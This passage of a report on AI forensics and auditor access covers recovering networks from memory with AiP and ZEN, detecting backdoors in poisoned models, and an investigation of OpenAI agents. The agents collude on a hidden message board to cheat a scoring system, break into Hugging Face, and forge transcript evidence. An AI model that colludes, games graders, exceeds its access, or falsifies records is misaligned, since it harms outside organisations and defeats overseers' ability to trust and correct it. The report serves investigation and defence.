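| B1 | 2 | 1 | 5008 | 0, −99.9 |
| W2 | 2 × 1 | 0 | 5016 | 1, 0 |
| W2 | 2 × 1 | 1 | 5024 | 1, 1000 |

On its own, the GPU image shows only the numbers 1, 1, 0, −99.9, 1, 0, 1, 1000. The third tensor is left over from before training. An investigator who used it would rebuild f and conclude that the device had no fault. AiP discards this tensor because its reference count is zero.

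In the last step, AiP copies the numbers into ordinary arrays, which the framework converts into new tensors. The old memory addresses can't be reused in the new program because programs use different addresses each time they start.

AiP can also recover the array that holds the network's input. This reveals details such as the order of the colour channels, which an investigator needs to run the network correctly. It can also reveal what the surrounding software did to the input. In the app that halves every reading before passing it to g, the array would contain 25 when the sensor had read 50. After an accident, the array might contain the last picture the network processed.

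### Tests on 30 models

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on four kinds of image network and one kind of text network, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch. The largest had 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered all 30 models, and each rebuilt network was as accurate on test data as the original. Comparing individual outputs would have been a stricter test, because two different networks can have the same accuracy, as f and g do on the whole numbers up to 99.

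Recovery took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes for PyTorch, but between 17 minutes and almost six hours for TensorFlow. TensorFlow's model objects are less directly linked to their tensors, so AiP had to search more widely and discard between 8 and 849 invalid tensors per model. It found none in PyTorch. Network size mattered less. In one version of TensorFlow, a text network with 2.8 million weights and an image network with 94.6 million each took about 2.7 hours.

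The researchers also tested two networks that were still being trained. They took ten memory images, one every five minutes, and added poisoned training examples during the fifth to eighth intervals. In the fifth image, the trigger's success rate had jumped from almost zero to about 98% in one network and 100% in the other. It stayed that high after the training data became clean again. The networks' ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test set would not have revealed the backdoor.

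With a series of images like this, an investigator could date the attack to within five minutes. After a real accident there would probably be only one image, which could reveal the backdoor but not when it appeared.

### The simulated car crash

To show why recovery matters, Oygenblik and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that keeps training its sign-reading network as it drives. An attacker adds doctored pictures to the training data, and the car later misreads a sign and crashes. One investigator tests the network in the car with AEVA, which looks for backdoors using only the labels a model returns. Another recovers the network with AiP and runs Neural Cleanse, which uses gradients to search for a small trigger.

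The simulation combined two image networks, four kinds of trigger, and three poisoning rates (6%, 10% and 16% of the training pictures) to make 24 poisoned cases, all with "speed limit" as the attacker's label. It also included eight clean cases.

| | AEVA, deployed model | Neural Cleanse, recovered model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned cases detected | 0 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Additional labels wrongly flagged | 0 | 4 |
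| Clean cases wrongly flagged | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Time per poisoned case | 41 to 58 hours | 1.4 to 1.6 hours |
| Time including typical recovery | 41 to 58 hours | 2.0 to 4.2 hours |

AEVA's highest score for the speed-limit label was 2.572, below its threshold of 4. The paper's text lists 32 correct detections for Neural Cleanse, but its table contains only 24 poisoned cases, so 32 is probably the total including the clean ones. The eight clean cases may also cover fewer than eight networks, since a clean network has no trigger type to distinguish it.

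The text also describes AEVA as two orders of magnitude slower, or about 100 times, but in the table it took 26 to 40 times as long as Neural Cleanse. The ratio falls to between 13 and 23 if Neural Cleanse's time includes recovering the same two networks in the same version of TensorFlow. With the longest recovery time in any of the tests, it would be between 5.5 and 8. Recovering the model first would still have saved more than a day in every case.

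In nine of the 24 cases, the backdoor trigger worked on less than 13% of pictures, and in one of those it worked on only 1.3%. Weak triggers don't explain all of AEVA's misses, because it also missed six backdoors that worked more than 98% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged the right label even in the 1.3% case, though instead of the attacker's trigger it may have found some other small change that made the network output "speed limit".

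The comparison involves only one detector of each kind, so it can't show that white-box detectors are better in general. AEVA performed nearly as well as Neural Cleanse in the paper that introduced it, and different settings or another query method might have done better here. An investigator with the recovered model can also run query methods on it without needing the car. This prevents the network from changing during the test, as it may over two days in a car that continues to learn.

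The researchers suggest checking the four false alarms by comparing the sizes of the reconstructed triggers. The trigger for "speed limit" was much smaller than the others. This works if there is only one backdoor, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance how many there are.

The investigator could also use the recovered network to link the backdoor to the accident, by photographing the signs near the crash and running the pictures through it. If the network misread a sign with a sticker on it but read the same sign correctly without the sticker, that would be good evidence of the cause. But it wouldn't show who put the backdoor there, and a later photograph may differ from what the car's camera recorded.

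### How ZEN recovers the code

AiP doesn't recover the code for custom layers, so it can't run a network that uses them. ZEN, which the same group presented in 2026, recovers both a model's mathematical representation and its code.

Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone whose vision network contains a layer type called Involution. An investigator uses AiP to recover 34 layers and 9.3 million weights, but can't run the network because PyTorch has no Involution layer. The code for that layer is also in the drone's memory, among 59,054 functions.

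The original source code usually isn't in memory, but Python translates it into bytecode, a more compact list of instructions, and keeps this in memory while the program runs. ZEN collects the bytecode of every function and keeps the functions that work with the model's layers, plus any functions they call. For the drone, this leaves 342 functions.

Besides its code, the model needs the right versions of other software to run, and not all of that software can be recovered from memory. ZEN therefore assumes that the developer adapted a public model, as many do. It compares the recovered model with a library of public ones, and the investigator downloads the closest match and the software it needs.

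For the drone, the best match was YOLOv5, a widely used network for detecting objects. The structures had a similarity of 0.82 and the code 0.98, for a combined score of 0.94. This fits a formula that gives the code three times as much weight:

0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.94

YOLOv8-SPD, another model in the tests, shows why code similarity should count for more than structural similarity. It is a modified YOLOv8, but its structure is more similar to YOLOv5 (0.58) than to YOLOv8 (0.46). Its code points to the correct base, with a similarity of 0.63 to YOLOv8 and only 0.15 to YOLOv5. ZEN ignores the values of the weights, so retraining a model on different data doesn't hide where it came from.

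ZEN then pairs the recovered functions with those of the public model. It first looks for functions with similar features, such as the same number of arguments, and then compares their code. If two paired functions differ, ZEN replaces the public version with the recovered one, and it adds any recovered function that has no match. Functions that exist only in the public model can stay, because the recovered model doesn't use them.

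To rebuild the drone's network, ZEN patched YOLOv5 by changing three functions and adding eight functions and nine classes. The rebuilt network scored 0.413 on a standard measure of object detection, the same score as on the drone. The researchers could then use its gradients to make adversarial examples, 82.3% of which succeeded.

Suppose the maker of g took a public network and replaced its ReLU with a custom operator, Gate, written in Python. AiP would recover all six weights and a layer called Gate, but couldn't run that layer. ZEN would find Gate's bytecode in memory and add it to a running copy of the public network. If Gate were in a compiled library, as in the earlier export example, the current version of ZEN couldn't recover it, because it handles only Python code.

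### Rebuilding the same models in ONNX

Oygenblik and colleagues tested ZEN on seven public base models and two customised versions of each, and it got all 21 running. They also checked whether an investigator could rebuild each model as an ONNX file using only the recovered weights and structure. This worked for all seven base models but only one of the 14 customised ones.

| Base model | Customised versions, with share of functions changed | Customised versions that ran from the ONNX rebuild |
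| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | KD (4.4%), HIC (3.2%) | KD |
| YOLOv7 | C3 (10.9%), GAM (9.0%) | None |
| YOLOv8 | Gold (37.5%), SPD (56.8%) | None |
| ResNet | Ghost (42.9%), SE (62.5%) | None |
| MobileNetV2 | Ghost (28.2%), MobileNetV3 (83.3%) | None |
| Llama 2 | Llama-PT (25.0%), Llama 3 (74.0%) | None |
| nanoGPT | LoRA (55.1%), RWKV (30.0%) | None |

YOLOv5-KD ran, but YOLOv5-HIC, the drone's network, did not, even though HIC had fewer code changes. The changes in KD were to the code around the network, so its layers were still those of YOLOv5. HIC had new layers, and the investigator had no code for them.

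The 13 failures therefore don't show that ONNX is unable to represent these models. An owner who has the code could probably export many of them, because PyTorch's exporter can break down a custom layer whose code uses only standard operations. The researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test whether an investigator could export a model that ZEN had rebuilt, though that should be possible for the same reason.

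The decompiler DnD could write ONNX files without the source code because compiled programs contain each operator's arithmetic. Recovered weights and layer names don't include that arithmetic.

Of the 21 recovered models, 15 scored exactly the same as the originals on the same test data. For the three versions of nanoGPT, a small language model, the error measure differed by 0.01 or 0.02, which the researchers attribute to resuming training. The evidence is weaker for the three Llama models. The researchers read the rebuilt models' output on 100 samples and judged whether the text was reasonable, so the 100% scores don't show that the models gave the same answers as before.

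ZEN also identified the correct base for all 14 customised models. Georgia Tech's *Is This Your AI?* presents this as a way for companies to prove that someone has broken a software licence. In a trial case, ZEN matched YOLOv10 to YOLOv8, whose code it builds on, with a combined score of 0.77. (YOLOv10 is a legitimate extension, and only played the suspect.)

In the main test, though, the correct base was always in ZEN's library. The algorithm chooses the highest-scoring candidate among those that share at least one identical function with the recovered model. If the true base were missing, ZEN might choose a related model that shares some code. A low score wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because two of the correct matches scored below 0.5. A model written from scratch might have no useful match.

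### Getting a complete memory image

AiP and ZEN both need an intact memory image. For their experiments, Oygenblik and colleagues copied the main memory with LiME, a free tool for Linux and Android. Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues (2026) report in *LEMON* that LiME no longer loads on many up-to-date systems because of new security features. Their own tool, LEMON, avoids this problem by using a Linux facility for running small programs inside the operating system. It needs no advance installation, and the researchers used it on two real phones. Because it copies main memory, an investigator would still need another way to get the weights on a computer with a separate graphics card.

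AiP's researchers copied the GPU's memory with a debugging feature of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, this feature is off by default. *Manually take Memory Dump?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, adds that switching it on affects only programs that start afterwards. In the crash example, somebody would have had to turn it on before the accident. Turning it on later would require restarting the network, which could erase anything it had learned since its weights were last saved. The feature also interrupts the program while copying, so it would be dangerous to use in a moving car.

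*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* warns that a model's weights disappear from memory when the program ends or the computer shuts down, so a crash that cut the car's power would erase them. Some data can remain after a program closes if the device stays on. Oliveri and colleagues recovered contact details from a phone after the password manager that held them had closed. A network takes up much more memory, though. The 94.6 million weights of AiP's largest test model occupy about 378 MB at four bytes each, and other programs may overwrite part of that at any time.

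Copying also takes time, so if the system keeps running, different parts of the image may come from different moments. An image of a network that is still learning could then combine layers from before an update with layers from after it. AiP worked well on learning networks in the five-minute experiment, but ZEN's researchers assume the image is free of corruption.

Both tools also work only with software they were built to support, currently Python programs that use common frameworks. AiP's researchers needed only three to five new data structure descriptions to support another version of TensorFlow or PyTorch, but an unfamiliar framework would need reverse engineering first. A developer who wrote a new framework or GPU driver might defeat both tools. The researchers argue that simpler tricks, such as renaming layers or adding unused code, wouldn't work, but they don't report experiments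 on this.

Hardware protection is harder to get around. Both tools depend on being able to copy the memory without being blocked by memory encryption or a secure area in the processor. AiP could process an image of a secure area if an investigator obtained one, but it cannot obtain one itself.

### Large models on protected servers

The largest model in these tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, ran on a computer with a single GPU. A model with a trillion two-byte weights would take up 2,000 GB and need at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that services may spread such models over several racks of computers. To recover one, an investigator would need images of the memory of every GPU and of the main memory that records what the GPUs' numbers mean. Neither AiP's tests nor ZEN's included a model divided this way.

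There is also less reason to recover these models from memory. Jain and colleagues note that services normally load a finished set of weights and leave it unchanged while answering millions of requests. The stored copy should therefore match the running model, unlike in a car whose model keeps learning.

If the operator doesn't cooperate, confidential computing may protect the servers, using hardware to keep even the data centre's owner from reading a customer's program. Jain and colleagues estimate that this slows responses by about 10% to 20%, and report that most services do without it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Neither source is neutral, since NVIDIA sells the hardware and Jain and colleagues are proposing another defence. Protection is spreading to larger systems. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat says was announced at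 the CES trade show in 2026, puts 72 GPUs, their memory and 36 main processors in one protected area.

Jain and colleagues point out that existing forms of confidential computing control who can read GPU memory but don't encrypt its contents, so someone with physical access to the chips might still be able to read the weights. Their defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to piece together. The serving software records where each piece is, and CloakLM doesn't protect against someone who can read that record. An investigator with a full image of the host computer's memory might therefore recover weights that a thief with only the GPU's contents could not.

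An investigator would probably need the operator's help to get that image, and an operator willing to help could more easily hand over the weights and code. A memory image might still be useful for checking that the servers run the files the operator supplied.

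## What access auditors and investigators get in practice

Outside evaluators of leading AI models mostly send queries and read documents the developer shares. Their access grew in 2025 and 2026. Some evaluators now get model versions without the usual safeguards, or can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave six outsiders roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Access to activations and weights is much rarer. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the outside investigators worked from records and couldn't query the main model involved.

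### What developers share with evaluators

Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports and found that evaluators often have only black-box access, usually for days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that fail.

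The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) got somewhat more for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text, a setup guide for outside assessors and answers to a questionnaire about risks. The list includes no activations, gradients, fine-tuning or weights. Reasoning text helps because a model that can't do a task and one that chooses not to may get the same score, and the reasoning may distinguish them. Charnock and colleagues still count access to this text as black-box access.

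The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Financial Times' *Google, xAI and Microsoft agree to US national security reviews* reports that CAISI's researchers routinely receive models with safeguards removed or reduced, and that the earlier agreements allowed more than 40 evaluations.

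Ordinary customers can buy fine-tuning for some commercial models, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. But the provider may filter the training examples, so Charnock and colleagues list unfiltered fine-tuning as a separate kind of access for evaluators. Outside researchers who need weights and activations mostly use open models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for AuditBench.

Internal documents can reveal problems that querying the model would not. Anthropic has shared unredacted drafts of its risk reports with METR since 2025. In May 2026, METR concluded that one section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of AI automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument relied on a survey about model use, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions.

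*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much they take on trust. At the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, the paper described the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

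Anthropic's October arrangement with METR goes further than earlier ones. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, for example, does narrow reviews of biological risks and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

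Evaluators can have access without being independent. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator inside the company, and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

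### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages and began working together to cheat. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

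METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside inquiry in which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To help them read this material, OpenAI gave them GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off, and they used about $400,000 of free credits.

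An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so the investigators couldn't query it and lacked even black-box access. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data when they asked, and they had a nearly complete record of what the model had done and written.

That record helped to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, the secret codes that prove an agent has broken in, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. The break-in alone might have suggested that they wanted to steal the answers,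 and a log of their commands alone would have shown their mistaken belief much less clearly.

The investigators could also estimate how complete their data was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing mainly because some transcripts had gaps or ended early.

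This check required a broader sample. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could have made attackers look more typical than they were. After METR described this limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board for any purpose.

### What METR could not check

METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. These didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach went. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI dates the first unsanctioned message boards to May, and that agents kept compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident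 Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights that might have let them edit it. METR thinks serious alterations are unlikely but can't rule them out.

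The volume of material was also a problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. When one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but this bias is a reason for some caution about that finding.

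The same experience counts against the suggestion in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. METR caught several of its errors by going back to the originals, which auditors with only the summaries couldn't do.

With the main model, METR could have rerun the exercise and changed one detail at a time, such as telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts, to see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they reran Mythos 5's exercise in simulation. Activations might have revealed motives that the model didn't write down. To learn how the behaviour arose, investigators would also need the training records.

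OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its wording and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

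METR's next investigation has broader terms. Anthropic engaged METR for an initial eight weeks after Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The extra transcripts should help METR judge whether the incidents are part of a pattern. Even with full access to its own test sessions, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of them but missed a set of others, and it found a fourth incident only when it went back to that set.

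### How access changes each stage of an investigation

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the results. In their example of the financial advice firm, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the cause, which might be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, malicious instructions hidden in its input, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

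| Stage | The firm | The model's provider | The regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Prompts, logs, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions | Also the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Frozen documents and timestamped records | Signed copies of the weights and data | Conversations and reported version numbers |
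| Analysis | The stored entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Poisoned fine-tuning examples appear to have caused the steering | A surrogate shows harmful behaviour but not its cause |
| Confidence when reporting | Medium | High | Low |

The regulator first runs into trouble at the preservation stage, because the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an answer and the model, settings and stored documents that produced it. For instance, a provider could sign each answer together with a hash of the model's weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters them). The regulator could then tell whether the model it was testing was the one that had advised the clients, but it would still depend on the provider to keep a copy of the old model.

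They advise investigators to collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Activations and the full prompt may last no longer than a single request, while weights and training data can survive for years. The provider usually holds the longer-lasting evidence, and the people harmed can't get access to it. They also consider recovering data from a GPU's memory largely aspirational. That is too pessimistic about weights, which AiP recovered in every test, but fair about the activations from one past request, because later requests overwrite them.

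The confidence ratings in the table are illustrative, since nobody has yet tested the framework on a collection of real investigations. They also don't account for conflicts of interest. The provider has the best evidence but may also be at fault. In the example, the provider traces the problem to its own fine-tuning data. If it had blamed the firm's stored documents instead, the firm could have cited its own tests, but neither the firm nor the regulator could have shown that the training data was poisoned.

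The Hugging Face case suggests that investigators can learn more from good records than the "medium" rating implies. METR had no access to the main model, yet it produced a detailed account of what the agents did and why they thought their actions would help. It could say much less about why training had produced such agents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes several duties that make later investigations easier. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19, which covers how long providers keep those logs. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to inform the provider and the authorities when they identify one. These duties take effect in stages.

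The Act also lets authorities ask for the system itself. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot. It can do so if the provider's documents aren't enough to judge whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. It has had this power since August 2, 2026. The article doesn't set a level of access, so a request could range from queries to much deeper access.

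Under Article 74, national authorities can get the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to check compliance, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Under Annex VII, the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems can ask for the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only after other reasonable means have failed.

Annex VII of the EU AI Act puts testing first and allows access to the model only as a last resort. This partly agrees with Google's 2021 claim that testing is always better than access to source code, but if that claim were true, the last resort would be pointless. Annex VII also goes beyond source code, since it covers the model's weights.

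The Act also has a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the main model in the attack was never put on the market.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they follow the rules for general-purpose models, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but doesn't define appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues propose their own interpretation, which the Code doesn't require: black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access for the biggest advances or when a release decision depends on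 the result.

In May, The Next Web described CAISI's testing agreements in the United States as voluntary commitments that companies can abandon at any time, and noted that no statute required evaluation before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models. The public therefore can't see what access the framework involves. In the autumn, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

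Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can range from reading a company's policies to running tests on its weights, so the value of these audits will depend heavily on what the auditors get to see.

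### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Someone who has the weights can copy the whole model, and Carlini and colleagues showed that even log-probabilities can reveal its hidden width. An evaluator who works for several companies might also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that stored the weights of several leading models would probably attract much more capable thieves.

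Misuse is a separate danger. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one may discover weaknesses that would help an attacker if leaked. METR's updates page describes two such projects in 2026, each lasting three weeks, that tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both found new vulnerabilities, which the companies couldn't have fixed without knowing about them.

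Giving access also takes money and staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visits, and a long evaluation can delay a release. If the developer keeps improving the model during those 20 business days, the evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce the work. They argue that the benefits may outweigh these burdens because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence for deeper access, since most of those voluntary assessments involve only queries and documents.

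### Interfaces, secure rooms and protected hardware

A controlled interface could in principle give auditors de facto white-box access, letting them run probes, gradient searches and fine-tuning. Developers already provide interfaces that let auditors query their largest models, see raw reasoning and test versions without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar interfaces for internal analysis, but METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol included no such interface. The developer would also have to stop auditors from combining harmless-looking answers to recover the weights, as in the earlier example with g.

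A **secure room** lets auditors work on the developer's premises and computers. In principle, they could run any analysis there, even on the weights, without taking a copy away. METR's visits to OpenAI show that this works for transcripts and interviews about a leading model, but its investigators didn't analyse any weights or activations there. Auditors may also be unable to check details after they leave. METR couldn't confirm which agent had ordered the search for Hugging Face passwords, because its investigators added that story to the report after leaving the building.

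**Protected hardware** could let an auditor analyze a model without reading its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. The developer loads the weights into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, and the auditor loads the tests. The enclave releases only results that both have agreed on. This suits analyses that the auditor can fix in advance, such as interval bounds or a search for backdoor triggers. It is less suited to exploration, because the auditor might need the developer's agreement for each new question, such as checking the threshold of the second unit in g after noticing that unit.

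A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, would let a developer prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. An auditor could then be sure that a company hadn't supplied f for the audit while its customers used g, but the proof wouldn't show whether g was safe. Charnock and colleagues think that both tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations before developers can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

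Confidentiality duties can limit what the public learns from an analysis, but they don't restrict which analyses an evaluator can run. Companies already use them for their largest models. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. The terms at Anthropic show that a developer can protect specific secrets without controlling the conclusions. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent outsiders from stealing weights from an evaluator's computer, so a developer would probably still want the evaluator to work through an interface or in a secure room.
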